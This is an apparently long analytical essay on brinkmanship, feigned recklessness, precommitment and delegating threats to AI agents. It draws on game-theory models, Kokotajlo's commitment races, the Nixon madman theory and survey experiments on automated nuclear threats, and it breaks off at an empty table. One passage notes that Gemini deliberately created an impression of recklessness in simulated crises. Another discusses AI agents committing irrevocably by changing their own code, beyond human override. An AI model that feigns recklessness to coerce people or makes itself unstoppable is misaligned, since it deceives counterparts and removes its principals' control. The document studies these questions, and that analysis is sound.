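In Acharya and Grillo's full model, either side may be crazy. After an attack, the defender offers the challenger a settlement. A crazy challenger accepts only if the offer gives it more than peace would have. A crazy defender makes a stingy offer and chooses total war if the challenger rejects it. The table applies their formulas to one set of payoffs from the paper.

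| Chance that the defender is crazy | Chance that the challenger is crazy | What a rational challenger does | Does it gain by attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.8% | Any | Never attacks | No |
| Below 4.8% | Above 23.3% | Always attacks | Yes |
| 0.8% to 4.8% | Below 23.3% | Sometimes attacks | No |
| Below 0.8% | 2.8% to 23.3% | Always attacks | Yes |
| Below 0.8% | Below 2.8% | Sometimes attacks | No |

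The percentages would change with the payoffs, but the pattern is general. A sane challenger gains by imitating a crazy one when the defender already has substantial doubts about the challenger's sanity and is itself very probably sane. If crazy challengers are rare, the defender resists often enough to cancel the gain, and if the defender may well be crazy, attacking is too dangerous.

Acharya and Grillo find that convincing everyone of a side's sanity can make a dispute worse. A side that looks saner must imitate madness less often for the imitation to stay convincing, which they call the reputation motive. But it has also lost the protection of seeming mad, so it may concede less often to discourage the other side from attacking. They call this the defence motive, and either motive can be the stronger.

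The crazy challenger in this model accepts one settlement and makes no further demands. A defender that expected a new demand after each concession, like the victim in Schwarz and Sonin's model, would have less reason to surrender.

### Bargaining with obstinate types

In a negotiation, recklessness may mean refusing to compromise. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two people dividing a sum of money, each of whom may be an obstinate type that insists on a fixed share. Rational bargainers imitate these types, so the negotiation becomes a war of attrition in which the harm from holding out is delay rather than disaster. Each side gives way at a steady rate that keeps the other just willing to wait, and the longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate.

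*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) describes this as a race between the two sides' reputations for obstinacy. Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, because a rational side that was sure it faced an obstinate one would concede at once. The side whose reputation would otherwise reach certainty later therefore concedes at the start with some probability. If it does not concede, its reputation jumps by enough for both to reach certainty together.

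Suppose both sides demand 60% and are equally impatient, but one has a 5% chance of being obstinate and the other a 1% chance. By Abreu and Gul's formula, the side with the 1% chance concedes immediately with probability 1 − 1/5, or 80%. On average it gets 40% of the sum, its rival gets 56%, and delay destroys the other 4%. Chances of 0.05% and 0.01% would give the same shares, because only their ratio matters when demands and patience are equal. If both chances were 1%, neither side would concede at the start, each would get 40% on average, and delay would destroy the other 20%.

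A more modest demand helps a side win the race to build a reputation for toughness. Abreu and Gul find that when bargainers can choose among many demands, delay disappears as obstinate types become vanishingly rare, and the more patient side gets the larger share. A side half as impatient as its rival gets two thirds of the surplus. Extreme demands are therefore a poor way to use a reputation for toughness in this model. Chicken is different because players can only stand firm or yield.

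Having time to reconsider also limits the effect of recklessness in brinkmanship. In the contest that Sorokin and Winter study, the chance of meeting a "wild type" that never concedes is vanishingly small. If it is 10% instead, and calculating sides have stakes between 0 and 1, the balance of gain and risk becomes

*h*(*x*) = −ln(1 − 0.9*x*) / 0.9 − *x*.

When the opponent may be reckless, the risk that a side with a stake of 0.5 accepts before conceding falls from 17.6% to 15.1%. For a side with a stake of 0.9, it falls from 75.4% to 61.1%. The effect on the side with the 0.5 stake is modest because it can test the opponent with a little risk at a time. A delegate that treated a slow contest as a single game of Chicken would concede much too early.

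A principal may also use the same delegate in several disputes at once. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, model a central player who negotiates with two others. Everyone sees every concession, and the central player is obstinate either in both disputes or in neither. The central player never does better than it would if the two negotiations were separate. It does worse if its reputation for obstinacy lies between those of its two opponents, because conceding to one reveals that it would concede to the other. The opponent with the weaker reputation gains most when the central player's other dispute has higher stakes. An AI delegate that runs the same policy in many negotiations is plausibly in this position, since a concession in one is evidence of how it will behave in the others.

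### How imitation loses value

A display of recklessness becomes less convincing as more calculating opponents copy it. Suppose one opponent in 1,000 is reckless and always makes a certain wild threat, while a share *m* of the calculating opponents make the same threat. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who makes the threat is reckless is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999*m*).

If nobody copies the threat, it proves recklessness. If everybody does, the chance stays at 0.1% and the threat carries no information.

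The worse the disaster, the more calculating opponents can copy a reckless opponent's threat before the delegate should ignore it. In the version of Chicken where the opponent waits to see what the delegate does, if a crash means a loss of 10, the delegate should ignore the threat once more than about 0.45% of calculating opponents copy it. This threshold rises to about 5% for a loss of 100 and 50% for a loss of 1,000. Above a loss of about 2,000, the one-in-a-thousand chance that the opponent is reckless is enough to make the delegate yield without any threat. Scepticism about empty threats therefore protects the delegate well in an ordinary negotiation but much less in a nuclear crisis.

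Fanning and Wolitzky describe other conditions that weaken imitation. If opponents who falsely announce a commitment outnumber those who really have one, it is better to wait for the announcer to back down. And if each side can get more by walking away than an obstinate opponent would leave it, seeming obstinate only drives the rival away, so no rational bargainer has a reason to do it. A company with another supplier has this protection, but a state whose territory is under threat may have no such alternative.

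People in laboratory experiments imitate obstinate opponents. In an experiment also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014) matched each subject with either another person or a computer that never changed its demand, without revealing which. Subjects made the computer's demand more often than a control group that always faced people. But they made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than Abreu and Gul's model predicts, so a delegate that expected human opponents to follow the model would concede too early or too late against some of them.

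### Cheap and costly signals

A display is informative only if reckless opponents are more likely to make it than calculating ones. Words alone usually fail this test. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky et al., 2026) points out that a state that would back down has as much incentive to say it will fight as one that means it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make such a claim more credible. A leader can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilize troops, or tie their own hands by making it politically damaging to back down later.

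A display of recklessness distinguishes reckless opponents from calculating ones only if an imitator would lose more from it than they would gain. In the version of Chicken where the opponent moves last, a calculating opponent who passes for reckless gets +1 instead of −1. If the display is a real risk of a crash, imitating it is worthwhile up to a risk of 2 / (*C* + 1), which is also the delegate's own threshold. When the loss from a crash is 100, this threshold is about 2%. An opponent that has run a 1% risk may therefore well be calculating, but one that has run a 5% risk is probably reckless, or has less to lose from a crash than the delegate thinks.

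Sawada and colleagues show that war becomes more likely when the penalty for backing down is too small, because states that would retreat then send the same signal as states that would fight. Challengers sometimes test the signal and run into a state that fights. Quek's experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* also support the importance of the size of the cost. All four kinds of costly signal tested could add credibility when the costs were high, but only one could when they were low.

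Actions can also convey information without being costly. Sawada and colleagues consider a state that decides which action it will take at each level of resolve before it knows how much it will care about a dispute. It could bind itself to this rule by law or with an automated algorithm. The actions then only have to be distinguishable, so the state can use the least costly ones. If high resolve is likely enough, the best rule is the reverse of the usual one: the state takes the costly action when it is irresolute and does nothing when it is resolute. A delegate that did not know about the rule would mistake an irresolute state for a resolute one, and vice versa.

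*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) shows that diplomatic statements can change beliefs even when making them carries no direct penalty, if the target has more options than resisting or backing down. A state that comes to see another as hostile may build arms, find new allies or strike first. The risk of provoking these responses may deter some bluffers.

### What a delegate would have to estimate

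All the thresholds so far assume that yielding ends the danger. If a reckless opponent might crash into a player that has swerved, yielding protects that player less. In the version of Chicken where both choose at once, if a reckless opponent does this half the time, the threshold for a crash with a loss of 10 rises from 10% to about 18%. If it always does, no estimate of its recklessness makes yielding worthwhile. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security*, the economist Sandeep Baliga likewise objects that nobody has a reason to change their behaviour for a leader who seems truly mad, because the leader may do something crazy either way. *Crazy Like a Fox*, a talk on the madman theory, argues that a reputation for madness makes a leader's threats more credible and promises of peace less so.

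The delegate therefore has to judge both whether the opponent would stop after a concession and whether it would stop without one. It also needs to know how often calculating opponents put on the same display, and what they give up or risk by doing so. Knowing only that an opponent seems reckless is little help, because an opponent can create that impression deliberately, as Google's Gemini did in the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence*.

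The share of opponents who are reckless may be the hardest quantity to estimate. When a crash means a loss of 100, the right move can depend on whether that share is 0.5% or 3%. A delegate would need to observe about 300 comparable contests without meeting a reckless opponent to be 95% confident that the share is below 1%. A firm that settles thousands of small disputes might collect such a record, but nobody has one for nuclear crises, where a delegate's estimate would rest mostly on its training and on what the opponent chose to show it.

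## Precommitment and delegation in theory

An opponent can precommit by giving up its ability to concede. Unlike seeming reckless, which requires making others doubt the opponent's judgement, this works even against a delegate that thinks the opponent perfectly sane. The usual illustration is a game of Chicken in which one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window.

### The steering wheel

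Suppose driver A does this and driver B sees the wheel land on the road. With the payoffs used earlier, B loses 1 by swerving or 10 in a crash, so B swerves and A gets +1. If both had kept their wheels and randomized, A would have averaged −0.1. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) gets the same result for a side that burns the bridges behind it. If a clash gives each side −5, burning the bridges raises that side's average payoff from −0.2 to +1.

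In a game of chicken, driver A can commit to going straight by throwing out the steering wheel. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognizes that two parties to an accident may have lost the power to prevent it at different moments. By throwing out the wheel, A leaves driver B the last clear chance to prevent a crash. The tactic works only if A cannot get the wheel back, B sees it go in time to swerve, and B hasn't already thrown out its own.

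Many commitments are easier to reverse than they look. In Schelling's house sale example, the buyer bets a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. Such a bet binds the buyer only if the seller cannot easily reach the third party.

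If B does not see A throw out the wheel, A gains nothing. B keeps randomizing as before, so A has a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −10, which again averages −0.1. But crashes now happen in 10% of meetings instead of 1%, and B's average falls from −0.1 to −1.9. More generally, if each driver loses *C* in a crash, A does better by throwing out the wheel than by randomizing only when the chance that B drives straight on is below 1/*C*. If *C* is 100, A has to be more than 99% sure that B will swerve.

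The remaining danger is that both drivers throw out their steering wheels. Suppose each decides whether to do so without seeing the other's decision, and they randomize as usual if both wheels are still in place. In the symmetric equilibrium, each throws out the wheel about 11% of the time. Crashes then happen in about 2% of meetings and each driver's average loss is 0.2, both twice as high as when neither driver could remove the wheel. Each driver would still like to be the only one with this option.

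### Delegates with harsher instructions

A principal can also bind itself by handing the decision to someone else. Schelling imagines a buyer's agent whose board has authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has no reason to ask for more. Union officials may do something similar when they raise their members' expectations before a wage negotiation. They would lose their positions if they accepted less, and management can see that.

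Limited authority can also protect a principal from threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock system. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who cannot open the doors. But the sign works only if the robber reads it before making the threat, because a robber who has already committed to violence may carry it out.

A delegate's instructions can be harsher than the principal's own interests. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied firms whose owners write their managers' pay contracts. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than the output adds to profit.

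For example, two firms make the same product at no cost, and its price is 12 minus their total output. If both maximize profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one owner instead promises its manager a bonus of 3 per unit, and the rival knows about it, the manager makes 6 units and the rival does best to cut its output to 3. The first firm's profit rises to 18 and the rival's falls to 9. The owner can recover the bonus by paying a lower salary. But if both owners use such contracts, each settles on a bonus of 2.4 per unit, and each firm earns only 11.52.

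Aggressive instructions help when the other side responds by retreating, as it does in Chicken, but they don't always help. When firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd found that managers receive less than the marginal profit, which makes them less eager to undercut the rival. Seeing this restraint encourages the rival to keep its own prices up.

### A known concession point

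The contest in shared risk shows how much a principal can gain, and what it risks, by publishing its delegate's instructions. As before, the side that concedes first gets 1, the other gets 1 plus its stake, and both get 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose an opponent knows that the delegate will concede when the accumulated risk of disaster reaches 10%. If the opponent's stake is *y*, it can concede at once and get 1, or wait for the delegate to concede and get 0.9(1 + *y*) on average. Waiting is better if *y* is above 0.11, so almost any opponent that cares about the prize will outlast this delegate. If the delegate instead holds until the risk reaches 50%, waiting gets the opponent 0.5(1 + *y*) on average, so any opponent with a stake below 1 does better to concede immediately.

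Against a reckless opponent, the delegate with the 50% rule has an even chance of disaster, and it concedes if disaster is avoided. A principal with a stake of 0.5 therefore gets 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 against an opponent that gives way at once. If a share *r* of opponents are reckless and the rest have stakes below 1, the average is 1.5 − *r*, so holding to 50% beats conceding at once only if fewer than half of opponents are reckless.

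The table gives this principal's average payoff for four published concession points. The calculating opponents' stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Conceding at once would always give the principal a payoff of 1.

| Published concession point | Opponents who give way at once | Average if no opponent is reckless | Average if half are reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stakes below 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
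| 25% | Stakes below 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 40% | Stakes below 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Stakes below 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The delegate that holds to 10% does worse than one with no firmness at all, because it deters hardly any opponents and so runs a risk against nearly all of them. Raising the limit above 50% would deter no additional opponents here and would only increase the danger against reckless ones.

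The 50% rule accepts far more risk than the principal would if it acted on its own interests. In the equilibrium described earlier, where neither side knows the other's stake, a side with a stake of 0.5 concedes at a 17.6% risk of disaster and has an average payoff of 1.122. With a published limit of 50%, the average payoff is 1.40 and the chance of disaster is 5%, even if one opponent in ten is reckless. But the principal needs to know the range of its opponents' stakes. Opponents with stakes well above 1 will outlast the delegate, which will therefore run the full 50% risk against them too.

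### Instructions the opponent cannot see

If the same delegate's instructions are secret, the advantage disappears, because opponents who expect an ordinary rival with a stake drawn from the same range will not concede any earlier. The principal's average payoff falls to 1.099, below the 1.122 it would get by following its own interests, and the chance of disaster rises from 11.5% to 22.8%.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) established a general form of this result. Hidden contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that the principal could write a contract that makes the agent serve the principal's interests perfectly, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. An opponent cannot react to terms it does not see, so the principal does best to have the agent play as the principal would have. Katz adds that these conditions usually fail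 in practice. Terms that a principal includes to motivate an agent, or to share risk with it, may then commit the agent as a side effect.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found another exception, in which the opponent can see that the principal has hired an agent but cannot read the contract. In their example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives it $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder bargaining in person would accept the low offer, so the proposer makes it. The responder can instead hire an agent on a tough contract, which pays only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. If the proposer can read the contract, it makes the high offer.

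With a hidden contract, the proposer makes the high offer if it thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough. In another equilibrium, the responder hires nobody because it expects the proposer to assume a weak contract. Koçkesen and Ok consider this equilibrium implausible because hiring an agent costs money, and a responder has no reason to pay for one who would accept the same $1.

That inference is weaker for an AI delegate. A firm may use one because it is cheap and works at night, so the choice to use one is little evidence of what its instructions are. The firm can publish the instructions, but it must then show that they are complete and that the delegate will follow them.

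Researchers use open-source games to study the ideal case, in which nobody can hide anything. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before play. The best language models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. But a language model is much harder to check than a short program, because its written instructions only partly determine its behaviour. Models also sometimes break commitments they have announced. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

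Disclosure also hurts a principal with a cautious delegate. Publishing a 10% limit encourages nearly every opponent to wait until the delegate reaches it. Keeping the limit secret may not help much if firm principals routinely publish theirs, since opponents will then take silence as a sign of a low limit.

### Commitment races

If the first visible commitment wins, each side has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could lead AI agents to bind themselves before they have thought carefully. The argument is about "consequentialists", agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, even one made purely to exploit it, unless the effect on its reputation matters enough.

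An agent moves "first" here if the other agent learns of its commitment while still able to adapt, regardless of which acted earlier in clock time. For example, a firm that publishes its delegate's binding instructions moves before a rival that reads them and then designs its own delegate, even if the rival has been in business longer.

An agent that commits early may commit to something foolish, and two agents that commit without knowing about each other may choose incompatible positions. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other sets the threshold at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable definitions of a fair division. The first maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the second gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible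 gain.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can differ considerably. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource. A can use all of it, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky division and B to the Nash division, their claims add up to about 117 units. Neither can back down, and each sees the other as the one making an unfair demand.

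One objection is that a sensible agent would foresee this problem and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would all benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing before the others do. They are therefore under pressure to commit when they know least.

A more serious objection is that giving in to threats harms an agent's reputation. A child who gives a bully lunch money can expect to meet the bully again, so even someone who cares only about consequences may refuse. Kokotajlo accepts that this is reason enough to refuse in most ordinary disputes, where the stakes are low. It may not be when a single threat is devastating, or when an agent does not expect to meet others who would learn that it gave in. Even in repeated games, an agent that commits early can sometimes hold others to terms that favour it.

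People seldom make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles, but Kokotajlo argues that AI agents might differ. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code. It might also be able to prove more easily that it had done so, and be harder to retaliate against. And people do make such threats where no authority restrains them. These are reasons to worry, but they don't show how often races to commit would happen, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is large.

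The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) disputes that commitment races put agents under time pressure. An agent has to commit before it learns what the other side has committed to, but it can think for as long as it likes if it avoids looking. The essay also proposes commitments that do limited damage if they clash. For example, two agents claim shares of a pie without seeing each other's claims. If the claims overlap, each agent destroys part of the other's share, by an amount that grows with the overlap. When both claim 51%, each ends up with 47%.

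The proposal works only if the claims add up to little more than 100%. Under the same rule, two agents that each claimed 60% would get 20% each, and if each claimed two thirds, both would get nothing. According to the essay, very capable agents should be able to guess each other's claims well enough to avoid this.

Its author soon found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment: it will yield to an opponent that bound itself to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception cannot have encouraged an opponent that did not know about it. But if agents add it, opponents that blindly make extreme demands win again, and the race returns. A commenter on the essay argued that agents should refuse such opponents anyway, to punish the earlier decision to become immovable. If yielding became common, more agents would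 make themselves immovable, and it would no longer be true that they had done so innocently. The author thought this might be right but was less certain than before that races end fairly. The original proposal's claim that a small overlap need not lead to a disaster still stands.

This debate is about agents that can predict each other far better than any firm's negotiating software can. Not looking may be harder for commercial delegates, because an opponent that can buy access to the same model can test it thousands of times before deciding what to commit to. Other proposals try to reduce the damage without first settling which side should prevail. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies commitments that replace a game with one that has the same strategic structure but better payoffs for everyone. Surrogate goals for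 delegates follow a similar idea.

### Human override

A principal that can stop its delegate has not made an irrevocable commitment, but there are good reasons to keep that ability. Slantchev points out that a system for automatic retaliation must be sensitive enough to detect a real attack, so it will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a falling satellite. American bombers on alert during the Cold War flew to points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a communications failure would not have started a war.

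An override weakens a threat because the principal will want to use it exactly when the threat has failed. Calculating opponents with stakes below 1 should all concede at once to the earlier delegate that holds to 50%, so an opponent who is still there a moment later is probably reckless. The principal would then do best to concede and take 1, since following the delegate's instructions is worth only 0.5. A calculating opponent can foresee this and hold on for a while to see whether the principal steps in.

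Suppose opponents believe there is an even chance that the principal will make the delegate concede when the risk reaches 10%. An opponent can wait until then and give way itself if the principal has not done so. Waiting is worth 0.9(1 + 0.5*y*), which is more than 1 for any stake above 0.22. The even chance of an override therefore cuts the range of stakes that the threat deters by more than three quarters. Against a reckless opponent, it reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to 30%.

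If the principal can step in only when the risk reaches 40%, the threat still deters calculating opponents with stakes of up to about 0.82, but the chance of disaster against a reckless opponent falls only to 45%. The delegate cannot tell a reckless opponent from a calculating one that is holding out, so an override that reduces the danger from reckless opponents also makes it safer for calculating ones to resist.

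In the literature on delegation, changing an agent's instructions mid-contest is called renegotiation. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that a contract has no strategic effect if the parties can freely rewrite it. Its harsh terms matter only after the opponent has defied them, and by then both parties would gain by dropping them. The contract can still have an effect when the principal cannot see what the opponent did. If the agent asks to change the contract, the principal cannot tell whether the opponent's move has made the change worthwhile or the agent simply wants better terms, so it may refuse and leave the original threat in place. This works in one of their bargaining examples but fails in a game with a different payoff structure. An AI agent that has no pay to protect gives its principal less reason for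 suspicion, so this exception probably helps less when the delegate is an AI.

Keeping an override secret may not convince an opponent that the delegate is unstoppable. Every principal would like to claim this, so an opponent has little reason to believe it without proof, and it is hard to prove that nobody in a company can shut down a server. Disbelief is dangerous if the claim is true. In Slantchev's example, a totalitarian ruler refuses to believe that Congress constrains an American president, and waits for a concession that the president cannot make.

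Restricting the override to technical errors is a possible compromise, but Schelling warned that any visible loophole weakens a threat. Once the opponent has defied the threat, both sides want to avoid the disaster, and the principal will be tempted to call the defiance an error. The restriction would need terms that leave little room for judgement, such as a sensor reading that an outside party can check.

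In the worked example, neither override improves on the principal's best alternative. When fewer than half of opponents are reckless, the delegate that nobody can stop has the higher average payoff, and when more than half are, the principal should concede at once. The case for an override rests on factors those payoffs omit. The delegate may misread the situation, the principal may have misjudged its opponents' stakes, and a disaster may hurt people who had no part in choosing the instructions. Public reactions to a threat that no human controls may also matter. But people can also make mistakes when they intervene. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which delegating to an autonomous agent kept people from changing course mid-game, which reduced the effect of their emotional reactions to what others did. An override would allow those reactions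 to affect decisions again.

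## What history and surveys show about reckless and automated threats

In theory, an opponent can make a calculating side give way by seeming reckless or by putting a threat beyond its own control. Diplomatic history, statistics on disputes between states and survey experiments offer some evidence of whether these tactics work on people, but none of it covers threats against AI agents.

### The madman theory

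The madman theory holds that a leader can gain in a confrontation by seeming insane. It goes back to a 1959 lecture by Daniel Ellsberg, who imagined a blackmailer threatening a war that would ruin both sides. McManus explains in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* that Ellsberg thought such a blackmailer could be "convincingly mad" in two ways. First, the target might find the blackmailer unpredictable and at least 1% likely to do anything. That 1% is enough if the target will tolerate only a very small risk of war, as in a game of Chicken where a crash would be disastrous. Second, the blackmailer might seem consistent but have strange preferences, such as not minding war. Schelling made a similar point about mental patients, who can get their way by threatening suicide because others believe they would do it.

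Neither man recommended the tactic to an American president, according to Tufts University. Ellsberg told McManus that the theory was a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

Richard Nixon named the "madman theory". His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled a plan to let the North Vietnamese hear that Nixon was obsessed with communism and couldn't be restrained when angry. Nixon expected their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to then be "in Paris in two days begging for peace". In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American forces on alert, and eighteen B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew near the Soviet border for three days. Tufts University notes that, by most accounts, Nixon's attempts won no concessions.

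However, the alert is a poor test of the theory. Some historians think Nixon meant it to discourage a Soviet attack on China, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, may not have understood its purpose. If so, the episode shows that a display of madness can go unnoticed, but it doesn't show how a government reacts when it believes the display.

### Which kind of madness helps

McManus argues that asking whether madness helps is too broad, because leaders can seem mad in different ways. Some appear to pursue extreme preferences rationally, while others appear to act without weighing the consequences. Either trait may be limited to certain issues or provocations, or may affect everything the leader does. The table gives McManus's prediction for each combination and the leader chosen to illustrate it.

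| | Extreme preferences | Acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **On certain issues or when provoked** | Helpful (Adolf Hitler, 1938) | Potentially helpful (Nikita Khrushchev, 1958–59) |
| **In everything** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein, before the 2003 Iraq war) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi, against the Reagan administration) |

The difference arises because a coercive demand contains a promise as well as a threat. The target has to believe it will suffer if it refuses and be left alone if it complies. A leader who seems ready to fight over one province can make both believable. If a leader seems ready to fight over everything, the threat is just as believable, but the target expects further demands and may prefer to fight at once, before the leader grows stronger. A leader who might attack on a whim has a similar problem, since complying does little to make the target safer.

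In September 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia with a large German population. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had called him "half mad" that month, but after meeting him reported "no signs of insanity". Chamberlain was certain refusing would mean war. Hitler also assured him that this was his last territorial demand in Europe, and Chamberlain told colleagues he believed it. Britain and France gave way. The promise had made conceding attractive, but it was false, and Hitler occupied Prague six months later. An opponent might exploit a delegate the same way, by claiming to be unreasonable about only one issue.

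Khrushchev had less success. In November 1958, he threatened to end Western military access to West Berlin within six months. British officials found him "remarkably emotional" and wanted to negotiate a new arrangement. American officials had also worried about his temper, but by 1959 a State Department report described his mood swings as strategic. Nixon, then vice president, came back from Moscow that July with the same impression. President Eisenhower accepted some risk of war because he thought backing down would gravely damage America's position, and Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September. McManus attributes the difference between the British and American responses mainly to the Americans' greater resolve.

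Saddam Hussein's reputation may have helped bring about the invasion of Iraq. A British intelligence profile from 2002 called him "a judicious political calculator" but also a risk-taker driven to expand his power. McManus argues that the Bush administration held a similar view, and so believed that he was seeking weapons of mass destruction and that threats would not stop him from using them. These beliefs gave it little reason to settle for a deal.

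These cases make the theory plausible but cannot establish it. McManus chose them from a small number of well-documented crises, knowing how they ended, and says that other factors also affected the outcomes. Chamberlain had many reasons to avoid war in 1938 besides his view of Hitler's mind.

The distinction between limited and general madness is also relevant to Donald Trump. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) argues that he does openly and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret. If opponents come to see this behaviour as normal for him, McManus's account predicts that it will win fewer concessions.

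### Reputations for madness in the statistics

McManus's statistical study, *Crazy Like a Fox*, covers far more cases. It measures leaders' reputations for madness by how often news reports described them with words for madness, and compares those reputations with militarized disputes the following year. In these disputes, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. About 12% of observations involve a slight reputation for madness and about 0.5% a strong one. The estimates account for military strength, distance, democracy and how often each leader had recently started disputes.

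McManus first tests whether a leader's reputation for madness deters other states from starting disputes, and finds in 62,384 yearly observations of pairs of states that it makes them more likely to start one. For a state that would otherwise face the average 0.7% chance of being targeted by another in a given year, the estimates imply a chance of about 1.1% if its leader has a slight reputation for madness and about 6% if the reputation is strong.

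This result keeps the same sign when McManus changes the measure or the sample, but its size is less certain. It shrinks by about two fifths among pairs of states that had a dispute in the previous fifteen years, so existing hostility probably explains part of it. Saddam Hussein also appears in 12 of the 20 observations that affect the estimates most, many of them from around the 1991 Gulf War, and other states had reasons to confront Iraq that were unrelated to his state of mind.

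The second question, whether the target hits back once a leader has started a dispute, is closer to brinkmanship. The estimates suggest that a strong reputation for madness makes targets more likely to resist. Targets responded with military action of their own in 42% of 759 disputes. For a dispute with that average chance of a military response, the estimates imply a 59% chance when the leader who started it has a strong reputation for madness (95% confidence interval roughly 47% to 71%).

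That finding is much more fragile. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with a leader who had a strong reputation. When McManus uses a continuous score for madness and drops the six disputes with the highest scores, the effect falls by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. It also disappears when reputation is averaged over five or ten years. An earlier version of the research pointed in the opposite direction, and LSE's *Trumps foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage* reported that its results on hitting back gave the madman theory some support.

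Relative strength seems to matter too. McManus corrected a coding error in the measure of military strength, which changed this part of the results considerably. In the corrected version, a slight reputation for madness helps leaders of weaker states. If the target would otherwise have a 42% chance of hitting back, a slight reputation lowers that chance to about 15% when the leader's state has 20% of the two sides' combined military capabilities. When the leader's state has 80%, the chance is 39% with a slight reputation, which is not a significant change, and about 68% with a strong one. McManus again attributes this to the lack of a promise not to demand more, because a powerful leader who seems mad is better able to come back and do so.

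Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were also less likely than others to hit back when someone else started the dispute. Their estimated chance of doing so was about 22%, compared with 42% for other leaders, based on roughly 50 disputes. This complicates using such a reputation to predict behaviour, because the reckless type in the formal models always fights and these leaders usually did not.

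The stakes in real disputes are genuine, but leaders don't get reputations for madness at random. They choose when to act wildly, and may do so when they are already desperate. A leader who really is mad may fail because of bad decisions rather than because of how others see them. And a target that doesn't hit back may have ignored the threat rather than conceded.

Survey experiments avoid the problem of leaders choosing their moment, because the researcher decides at random which respondents read about a leader who seems mad. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five of them and found that perceived madness gives leaders limited advantages against foreign adversaries but does them significant political harm at home, which could cancel some of the benefit. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research found. In a talk also called *Crazy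 Like a Fox*, McManus draws on survey experiments too but is more doubtful, reporting that leaders with a very strong reputation for madness have the most difficulty promising peace.

### Automated nuclear threats

Handing a nuclear threat to a machine is a form of precommitment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system, which used sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. This is only a partial precedent, because a person still made the final decision and the purpose was to guarantee retaliation rather than to win concessions.

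Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether full automation would make an aggressive threat more effective. British respondents read about a 2030 crisis in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

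Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In the first, they stated outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the other two because a real system might include an override. Each member of the public read only one version of the threat, but members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because so few MPs took part. The table shows the effect of automation in each study. The figure for belief in the second public study comes from *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

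| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
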